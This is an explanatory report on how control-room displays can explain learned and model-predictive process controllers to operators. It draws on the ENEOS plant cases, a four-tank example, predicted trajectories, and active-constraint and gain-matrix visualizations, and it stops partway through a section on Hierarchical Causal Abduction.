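# Explanation displays for learned process controllers

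## What operators need to know about a learned controller

A learned controller is an automatic controller whose rule for choosing moves comes from training rather than from an engineer's equations. The rule is usually a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, which is repeated trial and error with a numerical score for every result, mostly on a plant simulator. In an industrial plant, the moves are changes to valves, pumps and setpoints (the target values that other control loops hold). An explanation display is any part of the operator's screen that shows why the controller moves as it does or what it will do next. Operators need this information mainly because they remain responsible for the plant and may have to take over control at short notice.

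Operators work from a control room, at the screens of a distributed control system (DCS), the plant-wide computer system that reads the instruments and drives the valves. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the automation company ABB, reports that they may have several hundred signals available, spread over several process graphics. Automation handles most of the work in steady production but gives little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. Operators typically have to respond quickly, whereas an engineer investigating a loss of efficiency often has time to think. They draw on experience of that one plant more than on theory. They also take over from automatic control fairly routinely. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, notes that experienced operators halt automatic control and change outputs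 by hand when, for example, rain suddenly changes the air temperature.

### What each kind of controller could show

The simplest automatic controller is a feedback loop that measures one controlled variable, such as a level, compares it with the setpoint, and adjusts one manipulated variable, such as a valve position. The most common type is the PID controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. An operator can follow nearly everything the controller does from the measurement, the setpoint and the valve position, which fit in a small box on the screen. For example, the operator can quickly see that the level is low and the inlet valve is opening.

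Model predictive control (MPC) handles many variables together. It uses an explicit model of the plant to calculate a sequence of future moves that best meets its objectives within stated limits. It applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and calculates again. The controller holds the plan and the limits as numbers, so a console can plot them, and some do. Even so, Kotriwala and colleagues call it a known problem that operators lose confidence in MPC and switch it off, and they expect the same to happen with unexplained machine-learning models.

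Reinforcement learning produces something else. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, set out the parts with a small process example. The state $s$ is the condition of the plant, here a temperature and a concentration. The move $a$ is a setting of the manipulated variables, such as a high coolant flow. From a medium temperature, that move takes the plant to a low temperature with 90% probability and leaves it where it was with 10%, because of disturbances. After each move the controller receives a reward $r$, a number that is higher when the plant is near its target and energy use is low. (Bloor and colleagues use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The policy $\pi$ is the function from states to moves, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time.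 The value of making move $a$ in state $s$, and following the policy from then on, is the expected total:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\,\big]\quad\text{when the plant starts in } s \text{ and the first move is } a$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

After training, the plant needs only the policy network, which takes in measurements and outputs a move. The network doesn't output a planned sequence of later moves or a list of limits. Penalties for crossing limits may have shaped its weights, but the output doesn't show which penalty mattered for a given move. Some training methods also fit a second network that estimates the value, and engineers can keep it, but it outputs a single number, not a path. To show the controller's intent, engineers therefore have to add something, such as a plant model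 on which to run the policy forward or a method for estimating how much each measurement contributed to the move. The operator then sees the output of that addition, which may not match what the policy computes.

### Why taking over is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of the operator's difficulty. Automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails, but it removes the practice that both tasks need.

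Operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator changes a level with a few well-timed actions, while one out of practice makes it oscillate and then cannot easily tell whether the cause is a plant fault or their own handling. Knowledge of the plant also fades when operators don't use it. Finally, they lose their running picture of the plant's present state, which consists more of predictions and half-made decisions than of raw readings. Bainbridge observed that manual operators may arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel for the process. A forced takeover allows no such time, and it tends to happen when something is already wrong and the task requires more skill than usual.

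In her account, operators also struggle to monitor automation. Nobody can keep effective visual attention for much more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster. They can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement fell short, it is unclear what standard they should use. Good control can also hide a fault. For example, the controller may compensate for a slow leak and keep the level on target until the pump reaches its maximum output.

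Bainbridge was writing about automation in general. A controller that optimizes makes the takeover harder because it moves the plant toward the settings with the best energy use or profit. Those settings may be close to several limits at once, in a combination that no one has ever held by hand. An operator who takes over must decide whether to hold the plant there or return it to familiar conditions, and by what route.

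Bainbridge argued that if a human must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that the human can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Explanation displays are an attempt to keep the more efficient method and explain it to the operator on screen. Bainbridge had doubts about displays too, because operators will not watch one if the computer hardly ever fails, and a display so clear that it needs no thought may teach them little about the process.

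### Learned controllers in working plants

The best-documented case is a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan. The controller uses FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

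The companies introduced the controller in stages. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Chemical Processing*, reports that this took about 30 trials. Engineers reviewed the policy and trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The controller then moved the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's official adoption after almost a year of field testing. According to the latest report, Control Global's coverage of a talk by an ENEOS Materials manager at Yokogawa's 2026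 user conference, the controller has been in routine production for more than four years, with steam use about 40% below manual control. Yokogawa sponsored that coverage and one of its vice presidents wrote the *Chemical Processing* article, so most of the public record comes from parties with an interest in the result.

What operators see is less clear. During the advisory phase they saw suggested settings and, according to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), judged from experience whether each was appropriate. One of FKDPP's inventors explained in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* (2022) that staff must still monitor the autonomous phase from the control room, as they do with conventional control. The *Chemical Processing* article lists data-logging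 software for an "operation screen". None of these accounts mentions that screen showing a predicted level, an active limit or a reason for a move.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35-day run, a member of the plant's staff took several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The calls suggest that the operators needed an explanation of what the controller was doing. The run ended well, so stopping it would probably have gained nothing, but the operators had to phone a colleague to find that out. They are now comfortable with the AI, and the plant's staff put its reliability at 100%. That comfort seems to have come from long uneventful running, which is a reasonable basis for trust in ordinary conditions but gives little help when the controller goes wrong.

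A sceptic could fairly answer that four good years without any known explanation display show that none is necessary. The plant has other protection: rule-based limits on the controller, separate alarms and interlocks, and the option to stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. The control task is also small, with two valves on one column, and many of the operators presumably remember working those valves by hand. Bainbridge worried that this last advantage would disappear, since automated plants rely on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations will not have.

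In a second, much larger Japanese case, ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks began continuous autonomous operation of a crude oil distillation unit at the Kawasaki refinery in January 2024. *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (ENEOS, 2024) lists 24 key operating factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor. The Liaison Council's summary, which dates from the development period, gives the learning method as supervised regression, with a model trained on past plant data to predict product properties and flows. It also says the system should output "this is an unknown field" when the plant is outside the range of its training. That requirement dates from 2021 and does not establish whether Kawasaki's operators see such a message today.

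The University of Tokyo's *AI Guidance in Plant Operation* (2022) describes a minimal display. A control-room terminal shows operators the next ideal value for their manual controllers, and the entry for "output of evidence information" is "No". The paper presents this as a risk-assessment case with unnamed companies, so it may be an illustration rather than a real installation.

### The four-tank plant

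A column with 930 sensors is too complex for a first example of how a display works, so the running example is the four-tank plant, a laboratory benchmark that *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used to test explanations of a reinforcement-learning controller. Two pumps supply the water, and two upper tanks drain by gravity into two lower ones. The controller sets the two pump voltages to hold the lower tanks' levels at their setpoints. Its state includes all four levels and the distances of the lower two from their setpoints. A simple reward would be minus the sum of the squares of those two distances.

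The piping makes the process difficult to control because each pump affects the controlled levels in both lower tanks, one immediately and the other after a delay. Pump 1 sends part of its flow directly into lower tank 1 and the rest into the upper tank that drains into lower tank 2. Pump 2 sends part of its flow directly into lower tank 2 and the rest into the upper tank that drains into lower tank 1.

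A level can first move the wrong way, which is called an inverse response. Suppose that 30% of each pump's flow goes straight to its own lower tank and 70% goes to the upper tank on the other side. The operator asks for a higher level in tank 1 and no change in tank 2. Since tank 1 gets most of its water from pump 2, the lasting solution is to increase pump 2's flow, for instance by 7 millilitres per second, and reduce pump 1's by 3.

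| | Change at once | Further change as the upper tanks settle | Final change in inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tank 1 | −0.9 | +4.9 | +4.0 |
| Lower tank 2 | +2.1 | −2.1 | 0 |

Level 1 drops before it rises, and level 2 rises before it comes back. The controller's move is correct, but both levels look wrong for a while. An operator who sees only levels and pump speeds has good reason to step in then, but reversing the pumps would undo the move just before it worked. This effect, called inverse response, depends on the piping. For this manoeuvre, it appears when the two shares that go straight down add up to less than one. Kim and colleagues name inverse response as one of the situations where showing the expected outcome of a move is especially valuable.

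### From a display to a better takeover

The case for explanation displays has four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. The display is true to the controller.
2. The operator can read it in the time available.
3. It gives the operator correct expectations of what will happen.
4. Those expectations improve what the operator does.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the network computed. If a panel attributes the slowing of pump 1 to a high level in tank 2, most operators would find that sensible, but the tank level might have had no effect on the network's output.

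Little research has measured how long people take to understand an explanation. In 2021, Kotriwala and colleagues knew of only one publication on explainable AI that had done so. At Yokkaichi, operators following the old manual routine had about 15 minutes between adjustments. During an upset, operators may have far less time, with alarms sounding.

A display can represent the policy faithfully and still give operators wrong expectations if the plant does not behave as the display implies. For example, if an engineer runs the true policy on a plant model with the wrong flow split, the curve on the screen can miss the dip in tank 1 even though it represents the policy exactly. Expectations are also separate from confidence, so testing them means asking operators where level 1 will be in two minutes and comparing their answers with the plant, rather than asking whether they trust the controller.

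Designers most easily take for granted the step from knowing what to expect to knowing what to do. An operator who expects the dip can leave the pumps alone, which is a gain. But if the controller fails, the same operator has to work two coupled pumps by hand, and no display supplies that skill. More information may even do harm. Kotriwala and colleagues cite research in which greater transparency made people worse at noticing a model's sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

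## Predicted trajectories

The most direct way to give an operator correct expectations is to plot the plant's predicted behavior on the same chart as its past behavior. An MPC console can do this because the controller computes a forecast to choose its moves. A learned controller computes no such forecast, so engineers have to get the curve from another source, and it no longer shows the forecast used to choose the moves.

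### What an MPC console can plot

A full MPC trend chart shows recorded values to the left of a line marking the present. To the right, it shows the predicted path of each controlled variable, the planned moves of each manipulated variable, and the limits on both. Emerson, a maker of control systems, describes a similar operator screen for the MPC in its DeltaV system. The operator can change modes and setpoints, view the predicted trend, and see which variables the optimizer is maximizing or minimizing and what each is worth.

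MathWorks' *What Is Model Predictive Control?*, from the company that makes the MATLAB software, explains where the curves come from. At each step $k$ the controller picks the moves that minimize a cost, typically

$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(\hat y_{k+j}-r_{k+j}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(\Delta u_{k+j}\right)^2$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted controlled variable, $r$ its target path, $\Delta u$ a change in the manipulated variable, and $\lambda$ a weight that discourages large moves. The prediction horizon $p$ is how many steps ahead the controller looks, typically 10 to 20. The control horizon $m$ is how many moves it is free to choose, usually 10% to 20% of $p$ but at least two or three. A planned valve position therefore often shows two or three steps followed by a flat line. The flat part is a simplification that keeps the calculation small, but an operator could easily read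 it as a decision to hold the valve there.

The prediction starts from an estimate of the plant's present condition, which the controller corrects with every new measurement. In the simplest version, it takes the gap between the measured value and the model's value and shifts the whole future curve by that amount:

$$\hat y_{k+j}=y^{\text{model}}_{k+j}+\left(y_k-y^{\text{model}}_k\right)$$

If the model predicts a level of 12.0 cm and the instrument reads 11.7 cm, the controller lowers every later predicted point by 0.3 cm. This treats the gap as the effect of something constant, such as a small leak. The controller then optimizes again and discards the old plan.

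The plotted plan is the best sequence of control actions if nothing unforeseen happens. A change in the feed, a new setpoint or a tighter limit will alter it at the next step. It can change even without these, because the horizon moves forward and brings a new stretch of the future into the objective function. The model may also be a linear approximation that holds only near one operating point. Small revisions from cycle to cycle are normal, but if the predicted recovery stays five minutes away as time passes, the model is probably wrong.

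### Running the policy forward

A policy network outputs a move for whatever state it receives, but it can't tell the operator which states are coming. A rollout, or simulated future, gets those from a plant model $\hat f$:

$$\hat s_{j+1}=\hat f\big(\hat s_j,\;\pi(\hat s_j)\big),\qquad \hat s_0=\text{the present state}$$

To predict a trajectory, the computer gives the present state to the policy, applies the resulting move to the process model, and repeats these steps from the model's new state until the end of the horizon. Kim and colleagues chose forward simulation for their four-tank controller because it needs no retraining, though they note that a simulator may not always be available. A plant that trained its controller on a simulator already has one. The display also needs a value for everything the policy reads, including the upper tanks' levels, and an assumption about future setpoints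 and disturbances.

A rollout shows exactly what the policy would do in each simulated state, but the real plant may not respond as the model does. Although the training simulator is the convenient choice of model, training tuned the policy to do well on that simulator, including where the simulator is wrong. The forecast will tend to overstate the controller's performance as a result.

A single run also shows only one possible future. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object to displays of the most likely path because it may leave out much of what could happen in a plant with random disturbances. Repeating the run with different disturbances shows a range of possible trajectories but takes more computing.

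### A correct move that looks wrong

The four-tank plant shows what an operator gains from the curve. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) gives its equations and dimensions. For lower tank 1, the balance is

$$A_1\frac{dh_1}{dt}=\gamma_1 q_1+a_3\sqrt{2gh_3}-a_1\sqrt{2gh_1}$$

Here $h$ is the water level in a tank, $A$ the tank's cross-sectional area, $a$ the area of its outlet, $q_1$ the flow from pump 1 and $\gamma_1$ the share of that flow that goes directly to the lower tank. The middle term represents the water arriving from the upper tank that pump 2 fills.

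Suppose that both pumps deliver 10 millilitres per second and that 30% of each flow goes straight down, as before. The operator asks for level 1 to rise by 21 mm and level 2 to stay where it is. To hold the levels there, pump 2 must deliver 1.75 millilitres per second more and pump 1 must deliver 0.75 less, a quarter of the changes in the earlier example. If the controller makes both changes at once, level 2 rises by about 5 mm before returning. A controller designed to keep level 2 steady can do better by cutting pump 1 first and raising pump 2 a minute later. With the published dimensions, the levels change roughly as follows.

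| Time after the first move | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | −3 mm | −3 mm |
| 2 minutes | +5 mm | less than 1 mm from setpoint |
| 3 minutes | +13 mm | +1 mm |
| 5 minutes | +20 mm | +1 mm |

After one minute, levels 1 and 2 have both fallen, although the operator asked for a higher level 1. Pump 1 has slowed down and pump 2 has not changed speed. The operator would naturally conclude that the controller slowed pump 1 by mistake, and would speed it up again. But to reach the new level with pump 1 alone, that pump has to deliver 3.3 millilitres per second more than at the start. Most of the extra water ends up in tank 2, which eventually settles about 8 cm too high.

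A rollout would have shown pump 2 speeding up at one minute and level 1 turning upwards soon after. That gives the operator a reason to wait and a deadline. If level 1 isn't back at its starting point after about a minute and a half, the forecast has failed and waiting is no longer sensible.

### How the error grows

A rollout feeds each prediction back into the model, so small inaccuracies add up to significant errors over a long run. Ruggeri and colleagues call this a well-known problem with learned models. How fast the errors grow depends on the plant. Suppose the model overstates the inflow to tank 1 by 0.1 millilitres per second while the pumps stay fixed. The predicted level is 0.3 mm too high after ten seconds and 1.3 mm too high after a minute. The error then levels off at 2 mm, because a fuller tank drains faster. If a pump emptied the same tank at a fixed rate, the error would keep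 growing, reaching 21 mm after ten minutes.

The policy reacts to the simulated levels, so a good policy will steer the simulated plant to its setpoints even if the plant model is poor. The predicted levels may then end at the right values while the predicted pump speeds are wrong. An operator who checks only the levels would miss this error, so the display should also plot the predicted pump speeds.

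### Forecasts from the value estimate

Other methods start from the value network, which estimates total future reward, and try to recover when that reward arrives. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces the network's single output with a list containing the expected reward at each of the next $N$ steps and one number for everything later. The entries add up to the original output. In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The single values for going up and down are close, at 3.26 and 3.52, but the corresponding lists are very different, at $[0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26]$ and $[0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]$.

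Engineers can't extract a list of predicted rewards from a finished network that outputs only their sum, because many lists have the same sum. They have to enlarge the output and retrain the network with a new loss function that scores each entry separately. Towers and colleagues did this with trained networks that play Atari video games. Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor, and the new networks played about as well as the originals.

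The forecast is in units of reward, which is awkward in a control room. In the four-tank manoeuvre, with errors in centimetres, the reward would fall from −4.5 to −5.9 in the first minute and then climb towards zero. The operator would learn that performance will worsen before it improves, but not which tank is involved or whether its level will rise or fall.

Ruggeri and colleagues' temporal policy decomposition is more flexible. The designer picks any bounded quantity $o$, and the method estimates its expected value $h$ steps ahead, given the state and move at the present step $t$:

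$$D_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,o_{t+h}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\,\right]$$

If $o$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the result is the probability of that event at that step. In their test, a simulated taxi has to fetch and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the display showed a likely pickup at steps 4 to 5 and drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it showed a visit to the gas station first. The display revealed a threshold in the policy that an observer could hardly have guessed. For the tanks, $o$ could be the event "level 1 is below its lower limit", or the level itself, suitably scaled, which would give a curve in familiar units. An average can mislead, though. If a level is equally likely to rise or fall, the expected path is flat, but the plant will never follow it.

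The method trains separate predictors for the chosen quantities and doesn't need a plant model. The training data must cover many different controller moves, including ones the policy would not choose, so that the policy's move can be compared with an alternative. Few plant operators would allow such experiments, so in practice the data would probably still come from a simulator.

Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predictions with exact answers, which they could calculate because the taxi world is small. Average errors were tiny, and the researchers conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest error in the probability of running out of fuel was about 0.17 for moves that the policy chose and 0.34 for other moves. Errors were mostly underestimates, so a warning based on these predictions would tend to understate the risk. Ruggeri and colleagues leave continuous problems, which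 make up most of process control, to future work.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) predict states rather than rewards. Alongside the value estimate, they train a "belief map" of the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. Training updates the map whenever it updates the value, using the same rule. For methods that store values in a table, they prove that multiplying the map by the rewards gives exactly the learned value. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks. Because the map adds up visits over the whole future, it also doesn't show when they happen. The maps get large quickly, since dividing each of the four tank levels into ten bands makes 10,000 states, and every combination of state and move needs its own map.

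Yau and colleagues also prove that no one can recover such a map afterwards from the values alone. In their counterexample, two routes lead to the same total reward, so no one can tell from the value which one the controller would take. Anyone with the policy and a good plant model can still simulate the controller to see which route it takes, but the simulation does not recover the future that the value estimate reflected during training.

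The future a learned controller expects can differ from what a simulation shows. In one experiment, a blackjack player trained on a small, fixed set of past hands learned to stop drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21. A forward simulation of the same player shows how the hands turn out, so it doesn't reveal the mistaken estimate behind the choice.

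### Three meanings of one curve

A line to the right of the present can mean at least three things. It can show the controller's goal, which is the result its objective rewards, such as level 1 at the new setpoint. It can show the controller's own prediction, which helps determine its move. Or it can show a separate model's forecast of what the controller will cause.

An MPC console can draw the target path and the predicted path separately, and the prediction determines the moves. A rollout is a forecast made outside the policy, which would make the same moves without it. The role of the value network depends on the method. In some methods, the controller picks the move with the highest estimated value, so the estimate affects every move. In others, including the one that Kim and colleagues used, the value network helps to train the policy, which then acts without it. In these methods, a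 split value describes an influence on past training.

These distinctions matter little while the model fits the plant. Suppose a valve has drifted, so pump 2 now sends 40% of its flow straight down instead of 30%. The controller has rebalanced the pumps, and both levels are steady at their setpoints. The display corrects its old model for the constant offset, as MPC does, so its forecast matches the plant at steady state. The operator then asks for the same 21 mm, and the controller makes the same two pump moves.

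The controller's intention is unchanged, so a label stating it is still true. The value network, trained on the old plant, still predicts that the penalties will fade to zero. The rollout on the old model still ends with level 1 up by 21 mm and level 2 at its setpoint. In the plant, the same pump moves raise level 1 by only about 17 mm and leave level 2 about 5 mm too high. If engineers refit the model, the rollout will show this, but it will no longer represent the plant the controller was trained for. If a screen called all of these "AI prediction", the operator could not tell whether the controller had a bad aim or a good aim and outdated training.

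The drift is also hard to spot early. For the first minute, level 1 falls exactly as forecast, because only pump 1 has moved and its valve is fine. Each new forecast then starts from the latest measurement, so it always looks right at the present moment. Leaving earlier forecasts on the chart would expose the error, because the operator could compare them with what happened. An operator who takes over and copies the planned pump moves will fall short, since the drifted plant needs about 2.3 more from pump 2 and 1.3 less from pump 1.

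Larger drifts can reverse the forecast. Once the two direct shares add up to more than one, raising level 1 alone takes more from pump 1 and less from pump 2, the opposite of the original move. In *A Quadruple Tank Process Control Experiment*, Rusli, Ang and Braatz describe a teaching rig that crosses this boundary over time and report that no linear feedback controller can control it in that configuration. An operator following a rollout on the old model would keep waiting for moves in the wrong direction to work.

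### Evidence from operators

There is little evidence on how well operators use predicted trajectories, even for MPC. In *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators*, Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues (2016) built a promising set-up for studying this. It combines a simulated chemical process under nonlinear MPC (which uses a nonlinear plant model), a mock control room, and an editor for trying out new screens quickly. They argue that well-chosen information can increase operators' trust and their ability to monitor the controller. Their abstract presents the environment as a way to test this and reports no operator results.

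*Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* (Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) also reports that operators have switched MPC off because they could not understand its moves, even though MPC always computes a plan that could be plotted. The paper doesn't say whether those operators had the predictions on their screens, so the curves may have been shown without helping, or not shown at all.

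## Active constraints and margins to limits

A predicted trajectory shows where the plant is going, but often not why the controller made a move. In a plant with many coupled variables, the reason may be a limit on a variable that the operator isn't looking at. To raise level 1 by 21 mm in the four-tank plant, the controller normally slows pump 1 by 0.75 millilitres per second and speeds up pump 2 by 1.75. Suppose pump 2 can deliver only 1.0 more before it reaches its maximum, and an MPC is set to prioritize level 1 and let level 2 vary within a wide range. The MPC then has to speed up pump 1 by 1.0, and level 2 settles about 33 mm higher. An operator who doesn't know about pump 2's limit can't tell why pump 1 sped up instead of slowing down as usual.

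### Margins and multipliers

The margin is the distance between a variable and its limit, or $y^{\max}-y$ for an upper limit. A constraint is active when it restricts the controller's move. In an optimizing controller, the margin at the planned operating point is then zero. The multiplier is the gain in the controller's objective from relaxing a limit by one unit. Economists call it a shadow price, and control engineers often call it a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) multiplier. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) points out that a variable between its limits has a shadow price of zero, because moving a limit that doesn't restrict the controller leaves the objective unchanged.

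As an example, take two process units that share a steam supply. Their feed rates are $a$ and $b$, each tonne of feed uses one unit of steam, and a tonne earns 3 in the first unit and 2 in the second. The controller has to

$$\text{maximize } 3a+2b \quad\text{subject to}\quad a+b\le 10,\;\; a\le 6,\;\; b\le 8$$

with neither feed rate below zero. The first unit earns more from the same steam, so the controller fills it to 6 and gives the remaining steam to the second. The optimum is $a=6$, $b=4$, with a value of 26.

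| Limit | Margin | Multiplier | Effect of raising the limit by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared steam, 10 | 0 | 2 | $b$ rises to 5, value 28 |
| Feed $a$, 6 | 0 | 1 | $a$ rises to 7, $b$ falls to 3, value 27 |
| Feed $b$, 8 | 4 | 0 | No change |

The multiplier on $a$ is 1 rather than 3 because an extra tonne in the first unit takes steam from the second.

Now suppose the operator lowers $a$'s limit to 5, perhaps because a feed pump is vibrating. The controller raises $b$ to 5, and the value falls to 25. The second unit's limit, price and equipment have not changed, so an operator who watches only that unit will see its feed rise by a quarter for no apparent reason.

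A multiplier is valid only while the same limits stay active. If the operator keeps lowering $a$'s limit, $b$ rises one for one until it reaches its own limit of 8, when $a$ is 2. Once $a$ falls below 2, some steam is left over, and each further tonne cut from $a$ lowers the objective by 3 instead of 1.

Multipliers could be useful when an operator takes control, because the operator usually wants more margin than the optimizer left, and the multipliers show how much that margin would reduce the value. Adding one unit of margin on the steam and one on $a$ lowers the value by 2 + 1 = 3, to 23. But a multiplier does not measure danger. A pressure limit with plenty of margin has a multiplier of zero, however serious it would be to cross it. Multipliers also carry units, so a gain per degree and a gain per bar can't be ranked until someone decides how many degrees and how many bars are realistic.

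### The MPC Elucidator

In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) designed a support system for MPC operators. They started with a cognitive task analysis, a structured study of what people must notice, work out and decide in their job. They found that the existing screens, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not help operators monitor, diagnose or adjust the controller well.

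A patent filing from the same period, *Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), describes these faults in more detail. It probably belongs to the same line of work, though this is an inference. On the old screens, users read each variable's value and limits as text and had to work out the margin in their heads. Trend charts took up so much space that users had to look at them one at a time. Some systems had a table of gains (how much each controlled variable eventually changes when a manipulated variable moves by one unit), but generally only engineers used it.

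The redesign in the patent puts three regions on one screen:

- An overview contains a small symbol for the shape of each variable's recent trend, a list of critical variables, and a plot of the objective.
- A matrix lists the controlled variables along one axis and the manipulated variables along the other, with the gains where they cross. A small gauge beside each variable shows its value against its limits.
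- A detail view shows the selected variable on a larger gauge, where the user can change a limit by dragging a flag. It also has a log of changes.

One indicator compares the number of manipulated variables still free to move with the number of controlled variables that are at a setpoint, at a limit or beyond one. If the second number is larger, the controller has too few free manipulated variables to hold all of those controlled variables. In the steam example, the gauges would show that $a$ has no margin left, and a log of limit changes would show that its limit had dropped from 6 to 5. This is enough to explain the rise in $b$ to an operator who knows that the two units share steam.

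Guerlain and colleagues conclude that good interface design can greatly reduce the complexity of working with advanced automation and improve understanding of it. The task analysis evaluated the old screens, and the paper's abstract gives no measurements of operators' speed, errors or understanding with the new ones. According to Elnawawi, the designers consulted users extensively, but industry contacts reported that fewer plants adopted the Elucidator than expected. Elnawawi also relays the designers' concerns that users may find some graphics hard to decode and that one representation may not be able to hold so many relationships.

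### Tracing a move back to a limit

Two decades later, *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2022) reported many of the same problems in commercial products. It examined the two-stage controllers common in refineries. At each cycle, a linear program (an optimizer with a linear objective and linear limits) picks the most profitable steady state, and a second stage plans the moves to get there.

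A linear program's optimum lies at a corner where limits meet, so active constraints are normal in operation, whereas human operators typically keep a larger safety margin. The optimizer never crosses the limits on manipulated variables, but it treats the limits on controlled variables as soft. If it can't satisfy them all, it first relaxes those that engineers have ranked least important. A variable outside its limits may therefore reflect that ranking rather than a controller failure, and a display that doesn't distinguish the two can lead operators to take over unnecessarily.

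The diagnosis is harder when a controller has many variables. At the Burnaby refinery in Canada, the controller on a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, has more than 100. Each variable has a measurement, a target, an upper limit and a lower limit, so there are over 400 trend lines.

Many faults start when someone tightens, or "clamps", a limit because of a bad instrument or a temporary condition. Conditions may take weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten to restore the limit. Each forgotten clamp removes one of the controller's options, and the controller may compensate with a costly move such as cutting feed. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers* (2025), a poster about a 47-variable controller at the Slovnaft refinery, compares the ideal limits with those operators applied and notes that the differences can affect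 profit.

To trace such effects, engineers use an operation called partial pivoting. The ordinary gain matrix shows what happens when one manipulated variable moves and the others stay still. In operation, though, the controller moves other variables to hold the active limits. Let $u_f$ be the manipulated variables that are free, $u_l$ the ones at their limits, and $y_a$ the controlled variables held at theirs. Then

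$$\Delta y_a=K_1\Delta u_f+K_2\Delta u_l \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta u_f=K_1^{-1}\left(\Delta y_a-K_2\Delta u_l\right)$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are blocks of the gain matrix. The number of free manipulated variables equals the number of controlled variables at limits, so $K_1$ is square and engineers can normally invert it. In the steam example, $b$ is free, $a$ is at its limit and the controller holds total steam at 10. Both gains are 1, which gives $\Delta b=-\Delta a$. When the operator lowers $a$'s limit by one, $b$ rises by one. The ordinary matrix has no entry that connects $a$ to $b$, so nobody could read this off it directly. Pivoting can also reverse the sign of a gain, which is what happened to pump 1 when pump 2 ran out of room.

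*Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2023) presents two displays built on this work. The first replaces the numbers in the gain matrix with colours, green for up and red for down, because in troubleshooting the direction of an effect matters more than its size. The second, the Dynamic Constraint Map, gives each variable a row along a time axis, coloured to show whether the variable was at its upper limit, its lower limit or in between. When an operator calls to ask why the controller cut production, the engineer marks the time of the fault and hides every variable whose colour didn't change. The same filter shrinks the gain matrix. Lim and colleagues report that without such tools, finding the cause can take hours or days.

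The filter hides any variable whose status stayed the same, but the steam example shows that such a variable can still have caused the fault. When the operator lowers $a$'s limit from 6 to 5, $a$ stays at its upper limit, the steam stays at its limit, and $b$ stays between its limits, so no colours change and the filter hides all three. Elnawawi's thesis contains a similar case. A search that starts from a drop in a variable resembling feed rate has to go through all seven variables in a small controller before it finds the cause, a manipulated variable clamped at its lower limit. That variable is normally at its lower limit, so its colour might never have changed. A log of limit changes beside the map would cover this gap.

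Elnawawi and colleagues demonstrate their tools on industrial cases and compare them with current methods. The tools suit an engineer investigating an event afterwards better than an operator making decisions during it, but a short list of active limits could still help an operator who doubts the controller. The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* says that when operators doubt the controller, it may be right and they may need training, or the controller's ranking of constraints may need adjusting to their experience. An operator who can see which limit caused a move can at least check whether that limit is still needed.

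### Hierarchical Causal Abduction

Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, automate the search for the limit and report the result in a sentence or two. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its likeliest explanation. Their method draws on three kinds of evidence:

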